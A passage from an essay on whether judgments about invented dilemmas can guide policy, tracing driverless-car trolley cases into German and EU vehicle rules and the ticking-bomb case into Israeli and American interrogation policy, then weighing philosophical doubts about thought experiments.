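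Four of the 20 rules they published bear on dilemmas. Under rule 5, designers should keep critical situations from arising, for instance by limiting where the vehicles drive, improving sensors and brakes, and warning people at risk. Under rule 7, a vehicle in an unavoidable emergency should accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. In rule 8, the members wrote that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. They also wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons of accidents.

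Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another and sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk. Yet under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which sounds a lot like offsetting.

The commission explains that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. It compares such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they are. If five people are in the road and one is on the pavement, and you are equally likely to be any of the six, you have a five in six chance of dying if cars stay in their lane and a one in six chance if they swerve, so you would choose the swerving rule.

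But people's positions aren't random. Someone who usually walks alone on the pavement would be in more danger if cars swerved. The commission guards against this by requiring that the programming reduce every road user's risk "in equal measure". Taken literally, that is too strict, because it would rule out Program A in the example from Awad and colleagues, which made both passengers and cyclists much safer but helped passengers slightly more. A requirement that nobody's risk rise would be easier to meet and would still protect the lone pedestrian.

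The members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They thought it might be reasonable to save as many people as possible if everyone involved was already in danger, but they couldn't fully agree and asked for further studies.

They also used invented cases to test their own rules. In one, a car on a hillside road must either go over a cliff or drive towards children, and the members asked whether a programmer should make that decision for the person in the car. They noticed that the rule "damage property first" could cause serious harm if the property was a road tanker full of oil or a city's power grid. They kept the rule because it was technically feasible and would do the most good in most cases.

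One of the commission's five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm, and dilemmas take up about four of the 18 pages of discussion in the commission's report. Most of the rest concerns data, liability, surveillance and handing control back to a driver. The members acknowledged that vehicles did not yet have the information available in textbook dilemmas.

### What the law kept

Germany's 2021 law began as a federal government bill to amend the road traffic and motor insurance acts, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). It adopted only some of the commission's rules on dilemmas.

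| Commission's rules, 2017 | Government's bill, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people | Protecting human life has the highest priority |
| Do not distinguish between people by personal features | No weighting by personal features when a danger to life is unavoidable |
| Do not offset victims against one another | No such clause |
| Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | A general duty to avoid and reduce harm |
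| Do not sacrifice people who had no part in creating the risk | A similar clause, but only for manoeuvres ordered by a remote supervisor |

The government said in its notes to the bill that it wanted to take account of the commission's findings, particularly on dilemmas. It decided not to regulate individual dilemmas because any list of them would be incomplete. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill with some changes on 20 May 2021.

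Dilemmas didn't displace ordinary safety measures from the bill, whatever they did to the public debate. The bill sets ten technical requirements for a driverless vehicle, and only one deals with dilemmas, in two of its three parts. The explanation of those clauses fills about half a page. Under the other requirements, for instance, a vehicle must recognise its own limits and let a remote supervisor switch it off. Manufacturers must also carry out a risk assessment, and owners must store data from crashes and near misses.

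Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes that the trolley problem influenced the commission's report, which paved the way for the act. The commission's discussion of the trolley problem supports the claim that it influenced the report, and the government's notes support the link between the report and the act.

It is less certain that the law would have been different without driverless dilemmas. The commission's source for the trolley problem is a 1951 article by the German lawyer Hans Welzel, published 16 years before Foot's. The government tied the clause to the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life, and those guarantees might have led to the same ban on personal features anyway. The Moral Machine's results can't have prompted the ban, since they appeared more than a year after the commission's report.

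### An engineer's reading

The German law doesn't specify whether a car should hit one person to spare five. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that the car should normally just brake. Hölzer is a doctoral candidate in Hamburg who also works on driving ethics for Mercedes-Benz, so he knows the technology, but his employer has a stake in the rules.

Hölzer's article reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair on regulating these dilemmas. The book stages a debate between two fictional professors, one who trusts moral and legal principles and one who trusts surveys. Hölzer adds an engineer, Technico, who asks whether anybody could build what the professors recommend. He also finds the book inconsistent, because Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside as irrelevant to the moral issue when they defend trolley cases, but write that "probabilities matter" in their advice to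 lawmakers.

Hölzer finds a more precise rule in a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems. A car with such a system may steer away from an imminent collision only if three conditions hold:

- steering is at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for other road users;
- it doesn't cause a collision with anybody else in the car's predicted path;
- it doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

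Like the rule Gerdes and the Ford engineers devised, this lets a car move into an empty lane but not swerve into one pedestrian to save five.

Hölzer thinks the German law leads to much the same conclusion. It requires a car to reduce harm, and he argues that swerving isn't justified unless the car can predict the result well enough. That is a reasonable reading, but the clause doesn't mention swerving. If a car estimated 0.5 expected deaths from braking and 0.1 from swerving, a manufacturer could argue that swerving was the way to reduce harm, even though the outcome was uncertain. Hölzer also recommends braking only for as long as engineers can't manage such uncertainties.

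Hölzer also questions a statistic behind what Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding, that most people want to protect the larger group. They report that 81.6 per cent of participants in Bigman and Gray's second study still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer reads that figure as the share who chose equal treatment. If he is right, the book loses one of its main pieces of evidence.

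### The European recommendations

In 2019 the European Commission formed an independent group of experts. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues, 2020), made 20 recommendations on road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. Through the group, Jean-François Bonnefon, a dilemma researcher who had helped to run the Moral Machine, advised officials directly.

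Only one of the 20 recommendations is specifically about dilemmas, and it moves away from the trolley format. The group accepted that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a vehicle does in an unavoidable crash. It asked instead that this behaviour follow from how the vehicle distributes risk throughout its driving, to make roads safer and treat different kinds of road user more equally. This approach resembles the "statistical" version of the dilemma that Awad and colleagues described.

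But when the European Commission announced the report, it listed dilemmas first among three themes. Dilemmas can evidently get a larger share of the publicity than of the advice, which is one of the critics' worries.

### The claim that dilemmas cost lives

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised this worry early, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, a 2015 article on Stanford CIS's website. He had used a version of the trolley case himself in 2012 to warn engineers against assuming they always knew the right answer. By late 2014, journalists, regulators and academics were asking him "who to kill" more than any other question. For a short time, an influential working group he belonged to listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

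Smith thought people should ask how safe these vehicles must be before they go on sale. If developers wait too long, human drivers will go on killing people, but if they release the vehicles too early, the vehicles will kill people who might have lived. For emergencies, he suggested simple priorities such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in the lane. He was willing to accept that these would sometimes fail, because the larger benefits would come sooner. He implied that arguing over dilemmas could delay a technology that saves lives.

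Smith's account is good evidence of what people were asking one expert in one year, but it doesn't show what they did afterwards. A regulator might ask him about the trolley problem and still spend most of the week on braking standards.

Furey and Hill go further, arguing that the Moral Machine made dilemmas more prominent in people's minds than the ordinary causes of crashes, and that it showed only cases in which saving the most lives seems right. They say people then concluded that they had to choose between a moral car and one that would protect their families. In their view, this made people reluctant to accept automated vehicles, and the resulting delay will cause unnecessary deaths.

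Furey and Hill think the choice is false and use more trolley cases to show it. In one, a trolley will kill five strangers unless you divert it towards your own four children. Most people agree that you may leave it alone, so morality doesn't always require saving the greater number. But this does little to justify a car that favours its passengers, because the parent makes one decision about her own children, while a manufacturer that sells a million such cars makes a decision about everybody's children, including those outside the cars.

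The timing also counts against Furey and Hill's claim that the Moral Machine is "largely responsible" for the conflict between what people think is moral and what they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues had already found that conflict in their 2015 surveys, and the Moral Machine didn't open until 2016, so it may have made the conflict better known but can't have created it. Furey and Hill consider a similar objection, that the public discussion began by 2012, and reply that the confusion needs correcting whatever its source. That reply is fair, but they concede most of their charge against the project by making it.

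As evidence of the project's reach, they say that attention to the subject rose sharply around the time the project began, and that the project was the top Google result on the ethics of self-driving cars. They give no survey of public trust before and after, no interviews with buyers or officials, and no example of a permit or product that a dilemma delayed. By contrast, the effect of the 2023 Cruise crash is easy to trace, because California suspended the company's permits.

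### Measuring the cost

On the earlier assumptions, each day of delay leads to about 99 more deaths, so a week would lead to nearly 700. Furey and Hill's claim is therefore worth testing even if the effect is small, but the number of possible deaths doesn't make it more likely that dilemmas caused a delay.

Researchers could randomly assign people to play the Moral Machine or an unrelated game, then offer everyone a free ride in a robotaxi. If 30 per cent of those who played the other game accepted, the researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 27 per cent among Moral Machine players. They would also have to check again some weeks later, because a gloomy game might put people off for only an afternoon.

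Showing that the debate drew engineers away from other safety work would require different evidence, such as records of how they spent their time before and after it became popular. Himmelreich recalls that his engineering colleagues at Stanford spent their meetings on crosswalks, not dilemmas, which is slight evidence against displacement. Like Smith's account, this is an anecdote, but it is about people who were building cars.

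Hölzer also cites evidence that is closer to a measurement, a 2023 review by Franziska Poszler and others of research applying ethical theories to self-driving vehicles. They found that most publications did not discuss technical implementation. Engineers can reasonably complain that much of this literature was no use to them, but the philosophers who wrote it would probably not have worked on vehicle safety otherwise. Dilemmas displaced safety work only if they used up money, staff or official time that would have gone into it.

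Hölzer himself doesn't claim that this happened. He complains that recommendations based on dilemmas can be impossible to carry out, but he grants that trolley cases illustrate relevant moral principles well.

### What the attention may have paid for

Defenders can argue that dilemmas brought money and public interest to a subject that would otherwise have had little of either. The US National Science Foundation funded a project called "Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles". Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez note in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that the project's researchers planned to turn answers to ethical questions into algorithms, then use computer models to test the effects on public health under different risks. If interest in dilemmas helped win that grant, it also helped fund work on risk. The same foundation supported Furey and Hill's paper,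 which criticizes the Moral Machine.

The German and European rules against discrimination are a more important result, though their practical effect is limited for now. Hölzer points out that current vehicles can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, so the rules mostly forbid discrimination that isn't yet possible.

A vehicle can treat people unequally without weighing one against another. Hölzer describes three ways this can happen: small people are harder for sensors to detect, training data may include too few members of some groups, and engineers may optimise software for average performance without checking each group. A law against weighting by personal features does not obviously cover a car that detects children late. Engineers may have to label children in the training data to correct this, so lawmakers shouldn't extend the ban to every use of personal features.

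### Whether the question is political

Another objection is that moral cases can't settle what vehicles should do, because the question is political. Himmelreich points out that people disagree about which moral principles are true, so an answer based on any of them is unlikely to win the "broad societal acceptance" he thinks a solution needs. He wants a political process instead of one person's verdict.

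Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that this makes moral arguments useless. The strongest arguments for laws against theft and murder are partly moral, and nearly everyone accepts those laws. The comparison is limited, because people agree about murder far more than about whether a car should swerve towards one person to save five.

His other argument is better. If the question were purely one of social choice, people's preferences would settle it, whatever they were. But if most people wanted cars to spare the rich, there would be a moral reason to refuse. Acceptance is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

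Preferences may also fail to determine any answer. Suppose that voters form three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake in lane | Fewest deaths | Protect passengers |
| B | Fewest deaths | Protect passengers | Brake in lane |
| C | Protect passengers | Brake in lane | Fewest deaths |

Two-thirds prefer braking to minimising deaths, two-thirds prefer minimising deaths to protecting passengers, and two-thirds prefer protecting passengers to braking. Whichever rule the government adopts, a majority would rather have one of the others. Himmelreich could reply that he is asking for a compromise rather than a vote. But people looking for a compromise have to give one another reasons, and some of those will be moral.

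Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues separate politics from morality more sharply, and criticise Himmelreich and Roff for still calling their proposals "ethics". On their view, a moral question is about what I should do, given that other people's interests matter in their own right, while a political question is about what we should do, given our ends and the means we have. For example, whether I should pay to override my car's safety features when I am late for a meeting is a moral question, but whether the law should let anyone do so is a political one. They consider a political decision good if it helps the community achieve its chosen ends.

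This explains why a verdict about one driver doesn't translate directly into a law. But it makes Keeling's worry more pressing. If a community's chosen ends included protecting the rich at the expense of the poor, a rule that did so efficiently would count as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues can answer that most communities also value equality, but that answer depends on the community. They leave some room for trolley cases, which they think can help clarify the moral intuitions people would want a vehicle's behaviour to respect.

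Paulo and Kirchmair try to combine the two approaches. In their method, a policy gains support from matching public preferences and from fitting established moral theories, and they use human rights to break ties. On age, for example, surveys conflict and utilitarians and Kantians disagree, so they rely on the right not to suffer discrimination, which favours ignoring age. Hölzer objects that they don't explain how to balance preferences against theories, and that several policies may pass every test. Human rights may rule out sparing the young, but legislators could still have to choose between braking in lane and saving the greater number.

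## What happened when the ticking bomb was used to argue for policy?

Driverless-car dilemmas have produced only a few clauses in vehicle law. Governments have used the ticking bomb, a contrived case about torture, for longer. In the standard version, the police are holding a man who has planted a bomb in a crowded city. It will explode within hours, he refuses to say where it is, and only torture will make him tell them in time. Many people who oppose torture agree that the police may torture him. Some then conclude that the law should allow torture, or something close to it, in emergencies.

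Versions of the story go back at least to Jeremy Bentham. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, in *Hypothetical Torture in the “War on Terrorism”*, quotes one by Charles Black, from before the attacks of September 2001, in which an atom bomb is ticking somewhere in the city. The usual version stipulates six things:

- The police have the right person.
- He knows where the bomb is.
- There is still time to act on what he says.
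- Torture will make him tell the truth.
- No other method will work.
- Torturing him will have no later effect on the police, the courts or anybody else.

### Five conditions at once

The first five stipulations concern a single night, and a real official would have to judge how likely each one was. Suppose he gives each a 50 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Even if he were 90 per cent sure of each, the chance that all five hold would be only 59 per cent.

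The assumption that these conditions are independent is doubtful. The man who planted the bomb almost certainly knows where he put it, so the first two conditions tend to hold or fail together. If the second is 90 per cent likely given the first, the chance that all five hold rises from 3 per cent to about 6. Other conditions tend to conflict, because a shorter deadline makes other methods less likely to work in time, but also torture. If we know only that each condition has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all five hold could be anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

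A small chance of success doesn't refute the argument for torture. If the bomb would kill 1,000 people, a 1 in 32 chance (about 3 per cent) of stopping it would save about 31 lives on average, by the same kind of calculation that Goodall applies to cars. But officials who acted on that chance would torture an average of 32 people for every bomb they found.

In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2005) argues that this arithmetic leads to conclusions few people would accept. If only the totals matter, officials could justify torturing fifty prisoners to find the one who knows something, or torturing a suspect's child in front of him. Anyone who objects to that was relying on the bomber's guilt as well as the number of lives, but under a policy of torturing suspects, some of them may be innocent.

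Luban accepts that something like the ticking bomb story has happened. In 1995 police in the Philippines tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker, who told them about a plot to blow up eleven American airliners. But they tortured him for weeks, and they knew of no specific al-Qaeda plot when they began. Luban says preventing the attack therefore can't justify the decision to torture him. The police had also seized a laptop containing details of the plot, so torture may not have been the only way to discover it.

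### From a bomb to standing rules in Israel

By the 1980s, interrogators from Israel's General Security Service had been using physical pressure on suspects for years and lying about it in court. After two scandals, the government appointed a commission led by Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court. The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* relied on the necessity defence to conclude that interrogators sometimes couldn't avoid "a moderate degree of physical coercion".

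The commission considered a bomb about to explode in a building full of people, and its members thought it made no difference whether the explosion was five minutes or five days away. They then applied the defence to attacks that were not imminent but might happen at any moment. By 1994 the permission was wider still. In a report to the United Nations, published as the UN Committee Against Torture's *Consideration of Reports Submitted by States Parties Under Article 19* (1994), the Israeli government said it covered cases where a suspect had vital information about a terrorist organisation, such as where it kept its weapons, and no other source could supply it, so the suspect did not need to know of any bomb.

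These documents show that the hypothetical shaped the legal justification for physical coercion, but not that it started the practice. By the commission's own account, the service had been under instructions limiting physical coercion since terrorism cases increased after the 1967 war.

In *The Landau Commission Report* (1989), the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer objected that the commission had excused past physical pressure and also licensed it for the future. Later events support his objection. Israel's State Comptroller reviewed interrogations between 1988 and 1992, and the *Summary of the Report of the Review regarding Interrogations* (2000) became public only after years of secrecy. Veteran and even senior interrogators in Gaza had deliberately committed "severe and systematic breaches" of the commission's rules, and some interrogators continued to lie to courts and to their own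 superiors. The comptroller also acknowledged that they had been working during an uprising, under great pressure to get results quickly.

A 1996 case shows how far practice had moved from the ticking bomb story, in which interrogators know that the detainee has the information they need. On 13 November the Supreme Court temporarily barred the service from using force on a detainee, Muhammad Hamdan. The next day the service asked the judges to lift the order, and they did so that evening after reading classified material. They found a well-founded suspicion that he had information that could prevent serious attacks. They added that they weren't permitting anything illegal and hadn't heard which methods the service meant to use. Hamdan's lawyer said that there was now "blanket acceptance" of torture in every security case of a certain magnitude (Los Angeles Times, 1996). His claim went beyond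 the ruling, but the judges had removed a protection because of a suspicion.

The court finally ruled on the methods in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). Government lawyers used the ticking bomb to argue that if necessity would excuse an interrogator who used force to find the bomb, his superiors could tell him in advance when force was allowed.

Aharon Barak, the court's president, accepted the first half of this argument and rejected the second. He was willing to assume that an interrogator could plead necessity in a ticking bomb case, even if the explosion was weeks away, provided it was certain to happen and there was no other way to prevent it. But the defence applies to one person's improvised response to an unexpected event, and it is judged afterwards. An authority to interrogate needs general rules set in advance, and Barak held that only the legislature could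 provide them. The court therefore ruled that the service had no authority to shake suspects violently, force them into painful positions or deprive them of sleep in order to break them.

The distinction matters in practice because an interrogator who may have to justify himself at a trial has a much stronger reason to make sure that the bomb exists than one who already has permission.

Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the methods were illegal, but he was the only one of the nine judges who wanted to suspend the judgment for a year. During that time the service could have used exceptional methods in ticking bomb cases if the attorney general approved each one.

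Even so, the exception Barak left open was used in practice. The Israeli human rights groups B'Tselem and HaMoked reported in 2007 that officials had admitted several times that interrogators used physical pressure in "ticking-bomb" cases, and that the authorities customarily approved it afterwards. If interrogators can expect approval, a defence that applies only after the fact can work much like permission in advance.

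### The American debate and the CIA's programme

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, helped bring the hypothetical from Israel to the United States. He recalls in *Tortured Reasoning* that when he condemned Israeli interrogation methods in lectures in Israel, people from across the political spectrum asked him about the ticking bomb. After September 2001 he put the case to American audiences and asked who would support non-lethal torture, and almost everyone raised a hand. He argued for judicial "torture warrants" in a book and, according to the notes to his *The Torture Warrant*, in newspapers from San Francisco to Jerusalem.

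Luban reports that Senator Charles Schumer thought most senators would support torture to find a ticking bomb. In 2004, an official inquiry into the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, in Iraq, observed that most moral arguments for harsh treatment began with some version of the ticking bomb story.

The ticking-bomb scenario's influence on the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is partly documented. In November 2001, CIA lawyers drafted a memorandum that cited "the Israeli example" as a possible basis for arguing that torture had been necessary to prevent imminent harm. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that interrogators accused of torture might be able to plead necessity or self-defence. They relied partly on an article about the Landau report by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, which Barak had also cited. Officials had therefore seen the argument, but the claim that it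 persuaded them to use coercion is an inference. After an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, they might have approved the same methods without the scenario.

The Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its study of the CIA's programme in December 2014. Its staff had reviewed more than six million pages of records, identified 119 detainees, and found that interrogators had used what the CIA called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39 of them. Seven of those 39 produced no intelligence while in CIA custody.

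The CIA had defended the techniques by saying they produced life-saving information it couldn't have obtained otherwise. The committee examined 20 of the agency's most frequently cited successes and rejected the claim in every case. In some, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee said under coercion. In the others, the agency already had the information from another source, or the detainee had provided it before the coercion began. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said the committee had never found a real example of the ticking bomb.

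Two of the stipulations failed in the case of Abu Zubaydah, the first prisoner to undergo the techniques. CIA officers believed that he was withholding information about the next attack on the United States. Yet they left him in isolation for 47 days in the summer of 2002 without questioning him, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent attack. They then waterboarded him at least 83 times, and according to the committee he never provided the information they wanted, apparently because he didn't have it.

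In its response, the CIA admitted serious failures in managing the programme but rejected the committee's main conclusion. It said that detainees who had undergone the techniques had provided intelligence that helped stop attacks, capture terrorists and save lives. Republican members of the committee also dissented, and critics complained that the staff hadn't interviewed the officials involved. But the agency took no position on whether interrogators could have obtained the same information without coercion, and its director, John Brennan, called the link between the techniques and the information that followed "unknowable".

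That concession weakens the policy argument even if the CIA was right about everything else. If the agency couldn't tell years later, with all its records, whether another method would have worked, no interrogator could have known beforehand. So on the CIA's own account, nobody could have verified the ticking bomb scenario's stipulation that only torture will reveal the information in time.

### What a policy adds to a single act

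The philosopher Henry Shue and Luban most strongly attack the sixth stipulation, that torture will have no later effects. Shue conceded in 1978 that torture might be justifiable in some imaginable situations, but warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics", a line that Luban (2008) examines in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*. In 2005 Shue explained that the bomb story misleads in two ways. It adds convenient features that real cases lack, such as a prompt and truthful confession, and it removes features that real torture needs, above all an organisation that can carry it out.

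The ticking bomb story shows one desperate act by someone who would never normally torture anybody. But a government that wants torture to work in an emergency has to prepare for it. Luban asks who would train the interrogators, which doctors would keep prisoners alive, and whether researchers would receive grants to improve the methods. Those people would remain in place even when there was no bomb.

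He also points out that large organisations divide the work. A senior official decides whether a prisoner is a ticking bomb case, while somebody else interrogates him, knowing only that the usual rules no longer apply. Superiors tend to give vague instructions and avoid learning the details. At Abu Ghraib, military intelligence officers told guards to make sure a prisoner had "a bad night".

Luban concludes that escalation is the rule. Some of his examples, such as Argentina's military dictatorship, are weak evidence about a democracy with independent courts. The Israeli comptroller's findings are much better evidence because they concern a democracy whose officials had tried to set limits. But they cover only one security service during one uprising, so they show that escalation is a real danger but not how often it occurs.

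### Defenders of the case

Dershowitz calls the argument for allowing torture "very troubling", according to Opinio Juris' *Dershowitz and the “Ticking Time-Bomb” Fantasy* (2008). But he has no doubt that officials would torture someone in a real ticking bomb case, whatever the law said, and he would rather they did it openly. As The Nation's *The Torturer’s Apprentice* explains his proposal, they would apply to a court for a torture warrant, as they do for a search warrant, so that a judge would share the responsibility and the officer wouldn't have to hope to be excused later.

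The proposal answers part of Luban's complaint, since a warrant would identify who had made the decision. Whether it would reduce torture is an empirical question. Suppose that officials would secretly torture ten people a year without warrants. If judges approved 15 cases a year and two secret ones remained, the total would rise to 17. The comptroller's findings don't settle this, because Israeli interrogators got permission from their own superiors, not from a judge. The Hamdan case is a closer comparison, and it isn't encouraging, because the judges had one evening and classified evidence from the side that wanted the restriction lifted.

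A person can accept the verdict in the story and still reject the policy, as the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff does. He argues that torturing a culpable attacker can be permissible in defence of his victims, for much the same reason that killing him can be, but he opposes Dershowitz's warrants. He also rejects the argument that torture is uniquely evil because it turns the victim's will against himself. In a passage quoted in Wright's *Thought Experiments in the Law* (2023), he replies that an armed robber does the same to someone who hands over money for fear of being shot.

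The philosopher Fritz Allhoff holds that torture is morally wrong but can be the lesser of two evils in exceptional cases. He and Steinhoff have a good argument against the belief that torture would be wrong in every conceivable situation. According to Stoner and Swartwood's *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (2025), this is the belief that the ticking bomb tests. The comparison with self-defence is weaker when officials are unsure whom they are holding. Somebody pointing a gun has shown that he is a threat, but a suspect may be innocent, and Shue noted that a prisoner who knows nothing cannot end the torture by complying.

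Critics sometimes overstate their case as well. Wright quotes Marcy Strauss, a law professor who strongly believes that the hypothetical "almost certainly, will never happen". A German case from 2002 came close, though it involved no bomb. Frankfurt police had arrested a man who had collected the ransom for a kidnapped boy. On the deputy police chief's orders, an officer threatened him with severe pain, and within minutes he said where the boy was. The police had the right man and he knew the answer, but he had killed the boy before they arrested him. A court convicted both policemen in 2004 but gave them only suspended fines.

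Ron Hassner, a political scientist, warned opponents of torture against weak arguments in *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022). One obvious example is the claim that torture never produces true information, which a single counterexample refutes. Hassner's own research on the records of the Spanish Inquisition suggests that torture sometimes produced accurate information. But the inquisitors worked slowly and used it mainly to check what they had learned from other sources. This evidence counts equally against the blanket claim that torture doesn't work and the ticking bomb story, in which interrogators have a few hours and nothing to check the answer against.

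### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar emergency in February 2006. A law passed the previous year allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone apparently meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Both cases weigh a few lives against many, but the plane's passengers are innocent and would probably die anyway.

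The court struck the provision down on two grounds. First, the judges read the constitution as not allowing the federal government to use military weapons for this purpose within Germany, which alone was enough to invalidate the whole provision. Second, they held that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to rescue others.

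The judges also discussed how little a minister would know. Associations of pilots and cabin crew had told them that people on the ground could rarely be sure what was happening on board. Because planes cross Germany quickly, the minister would have to decide within minutes, from reports passed along a chain of people. The judges found it unthinkable for a law to authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people despite such uncertainty.

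The minister's uncertainty about the facts strengthened the ruling on dignity, but the ruling doesn't seem to depend on it. The judges rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. That reasoning would apply even if the minister knew all the facts. Uncertainty was also not enough by itself to violate dignity. The judges found that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate anybody's dignity, although a minister could be mistaken about the facts then too. In 2012 the full court relaxed its position on using military weapons in extreme catastrophes, which left dignity as the main obstacle to a new law of the same kind.

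The judgment's main moral argument would hold even if every stipulation were true, so it offers little support to critics of torture who rely only on the facts being uncertain. The judges left open whether someone who shot down such a plane would be guilty of a crime. Barak had similarly distinguished between authorising an act in advance and excusing it afterwards, and in Germany too this distinction left some room for the exceptional case. In September 2007 the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order to shoot anyway if there was no other way to protect the public.

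## When can a judgment about an invented case guide a real decision?

Israel's Landau Commission turned a judgment about one imagined bomb into standing rules for interrogators. In 2016 the philosopher James Wilson offered two terms that help locate mistakes of this kind. An invented case has internal validity if it produces a confident and unbiased judgment about the point its author wants to test. It has external validity if that judgment also holds in other settings.

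Wilson compares invented cases with clinical trials, which can fail in the same two ways. *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?* (Furman 2021) describes an ideal trial of a headache drug. Those who take the drug and those who don't should be alike in age, sex, weight, smoking and sleep, so that only the drug can explain why one group recovers faster. That gives the trial internal validity. But if all the volunteers were healthy 25-year-olds, a doctor couldn't assume that the drug would work as well or as safely for a 75-year-old with kidney disease.

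Judgments about driverless-car dilemmas can be hard to interpret and can be wrong for real cars. Lawlor avoids the philosopher Jason Millar's well-known version of the tunnel case because it varies too much at once. The reader has to choose between a passenger and a pedestrian, but the pedestrian is also a child who has tripped. Someone who wants to save the child may be responding to his age, his bad luck or his being outside the car. If both people were adults and neither had fallen, the reader's judgment would be easier to interpret. It might still be wrong for a real car, which can't predict with certainty whether it will hit anyone.

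### What simplification can remove

Furman uses "confounders" for details that distract people from the point of a case. She worries that a philosopher who removes them may also remove "support factors", which the thing under study needs in order to work. A scientist who tested matches in an airless chamber, for example, would conclude that striking them never causes a fire.

One of Furman's examples is a case that Thomson published in 1971. You wake up to find that a society of music lovers has connected a famous violinist to your kidneys, and he will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson expected readers to agree that you may disconnect him, and she argued that morality likewise doesn't require a pregnant woman to act as a life-support machine. Furman compares this story with recent work on pregnancy by the philosopher Elselijn Kingma. A fetus is embedded in the wall of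 the womb and, early on, completely covered by it, so it is much less like a stranger plugged into another person's body than the story suggests.

How much the anatomy of pregnancy matters depends on how readers use the violinist case. If they treat the violinist as a stand-in for a fetus, the anatomy may weaken the comparison. But regardless of the anatomy, the case is a counterexample to the belief that one person's right to life always outweighs another person's control over her own body.

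Furman recommends checking invented cases against real ones. A philosopher can vary the details of an imaginary case, but only the details that come to mind. She accepts that descriptions of real events also leave things out, but other people can compare those descriptions with what happened. The Cruise crash in San Francisco supports her recommendation. Driverless dilemmas normally end with the impact, but some of the pedestrian's injuries in that crash came afterwards, when the car tried to pull over.

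### Doubts about imaginary cases

The philosopher Allen Wood thinks trolley cases leave out most of what normally matters. Nyholm recounts that Wood admired the novelist Dorothy Allison's response to a story in which the only lifeboat can reach either five people or one. She refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Wood found her response far more sensible than what most philosophers say about such examples.

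Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, lists two related complaints about the trolley case. The forced choice rules out good answers such as "Try to save all six". The story also implies that at least one of the options is morally legitimate and that further facts, such as whether the workers had permission to be on the track, don't matter.

Allison's question is the right one for a shipowner, who can still equip the ship, but it doesn't help a sailor who is already in the only boat. An engineer is nearly always in the shipowner's position, because she can still change the car. Wood's objection is therefore stronger against using dilemmas to design vehicles than against using them to study ethics.

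Drawing on the philosopher Jakob Elster's work on how outlandish an imaginary case may be, Brun separates improbable cases from those that are biologically or technologically impossible, such as people who divide in two. R. M. Hare argued that practical principles only have to give the right results in our world, so impossible cases can't discredit them. A rule for vehicles is a practical principle. But anyone who claims that an act is wrong in all possible circumstances has to defend that claim in outlandish cases too.

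Brun denies that realistic cases always lead to more reliable judgments, since real events are full of distractions. An unrealistic case becomes a problem when it takes away knowledge that people need to answer the question. Most dilemmas about driverless cars are only improbable, so they largely escape this objection. But a car that can predict exactly who will die is hard to imagine. Readers have no experience of such machines, and the car could presumably have detected the danger earlier and slowed down.

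Jonathan Dancy concludes that arguments from imaginary cases to real ones are unreliable, and his objection applies even when the imaginary case is plausible. A real case always has details that the description of an imaginary one leaves out, and any of them might reverse the verdict. For example, a reader may decide that a car should never cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, and then learn that the other lane is empty.

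Brun answers that an analogy only has to support a conclusion, not prove it. He also suggests that it is better to move from one case to another by stating a principle that covers both. Other people can then test the principle on further cases, whereas they have much less to test if somebody says only that the two cases are alike.

Crain (2023), in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, is more concerned about ordinary life. Trolley cases involve very high stakes, but most people's moral decisions don't. The cases also present decisions as made in isolation, without outside influence and with full self-awareness, which is seldom true of real decisions. They include almost no detail about the person deciding, so readers fill it in themselves. Crain thinks readers tend to imagine someone from a rich Western country, and that this leaves many real people out of ethics.

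### The defence: cases test beliefs

In reply to Crain, Stoner and Swartwood defend the trolley method and argue that he overlooks what invented cases are for. A competent author designs a case to show readers that a particular belief conflicts with their own judgment about the case.

| Case | Belief under test | Expected judgment |
|---|---|---|
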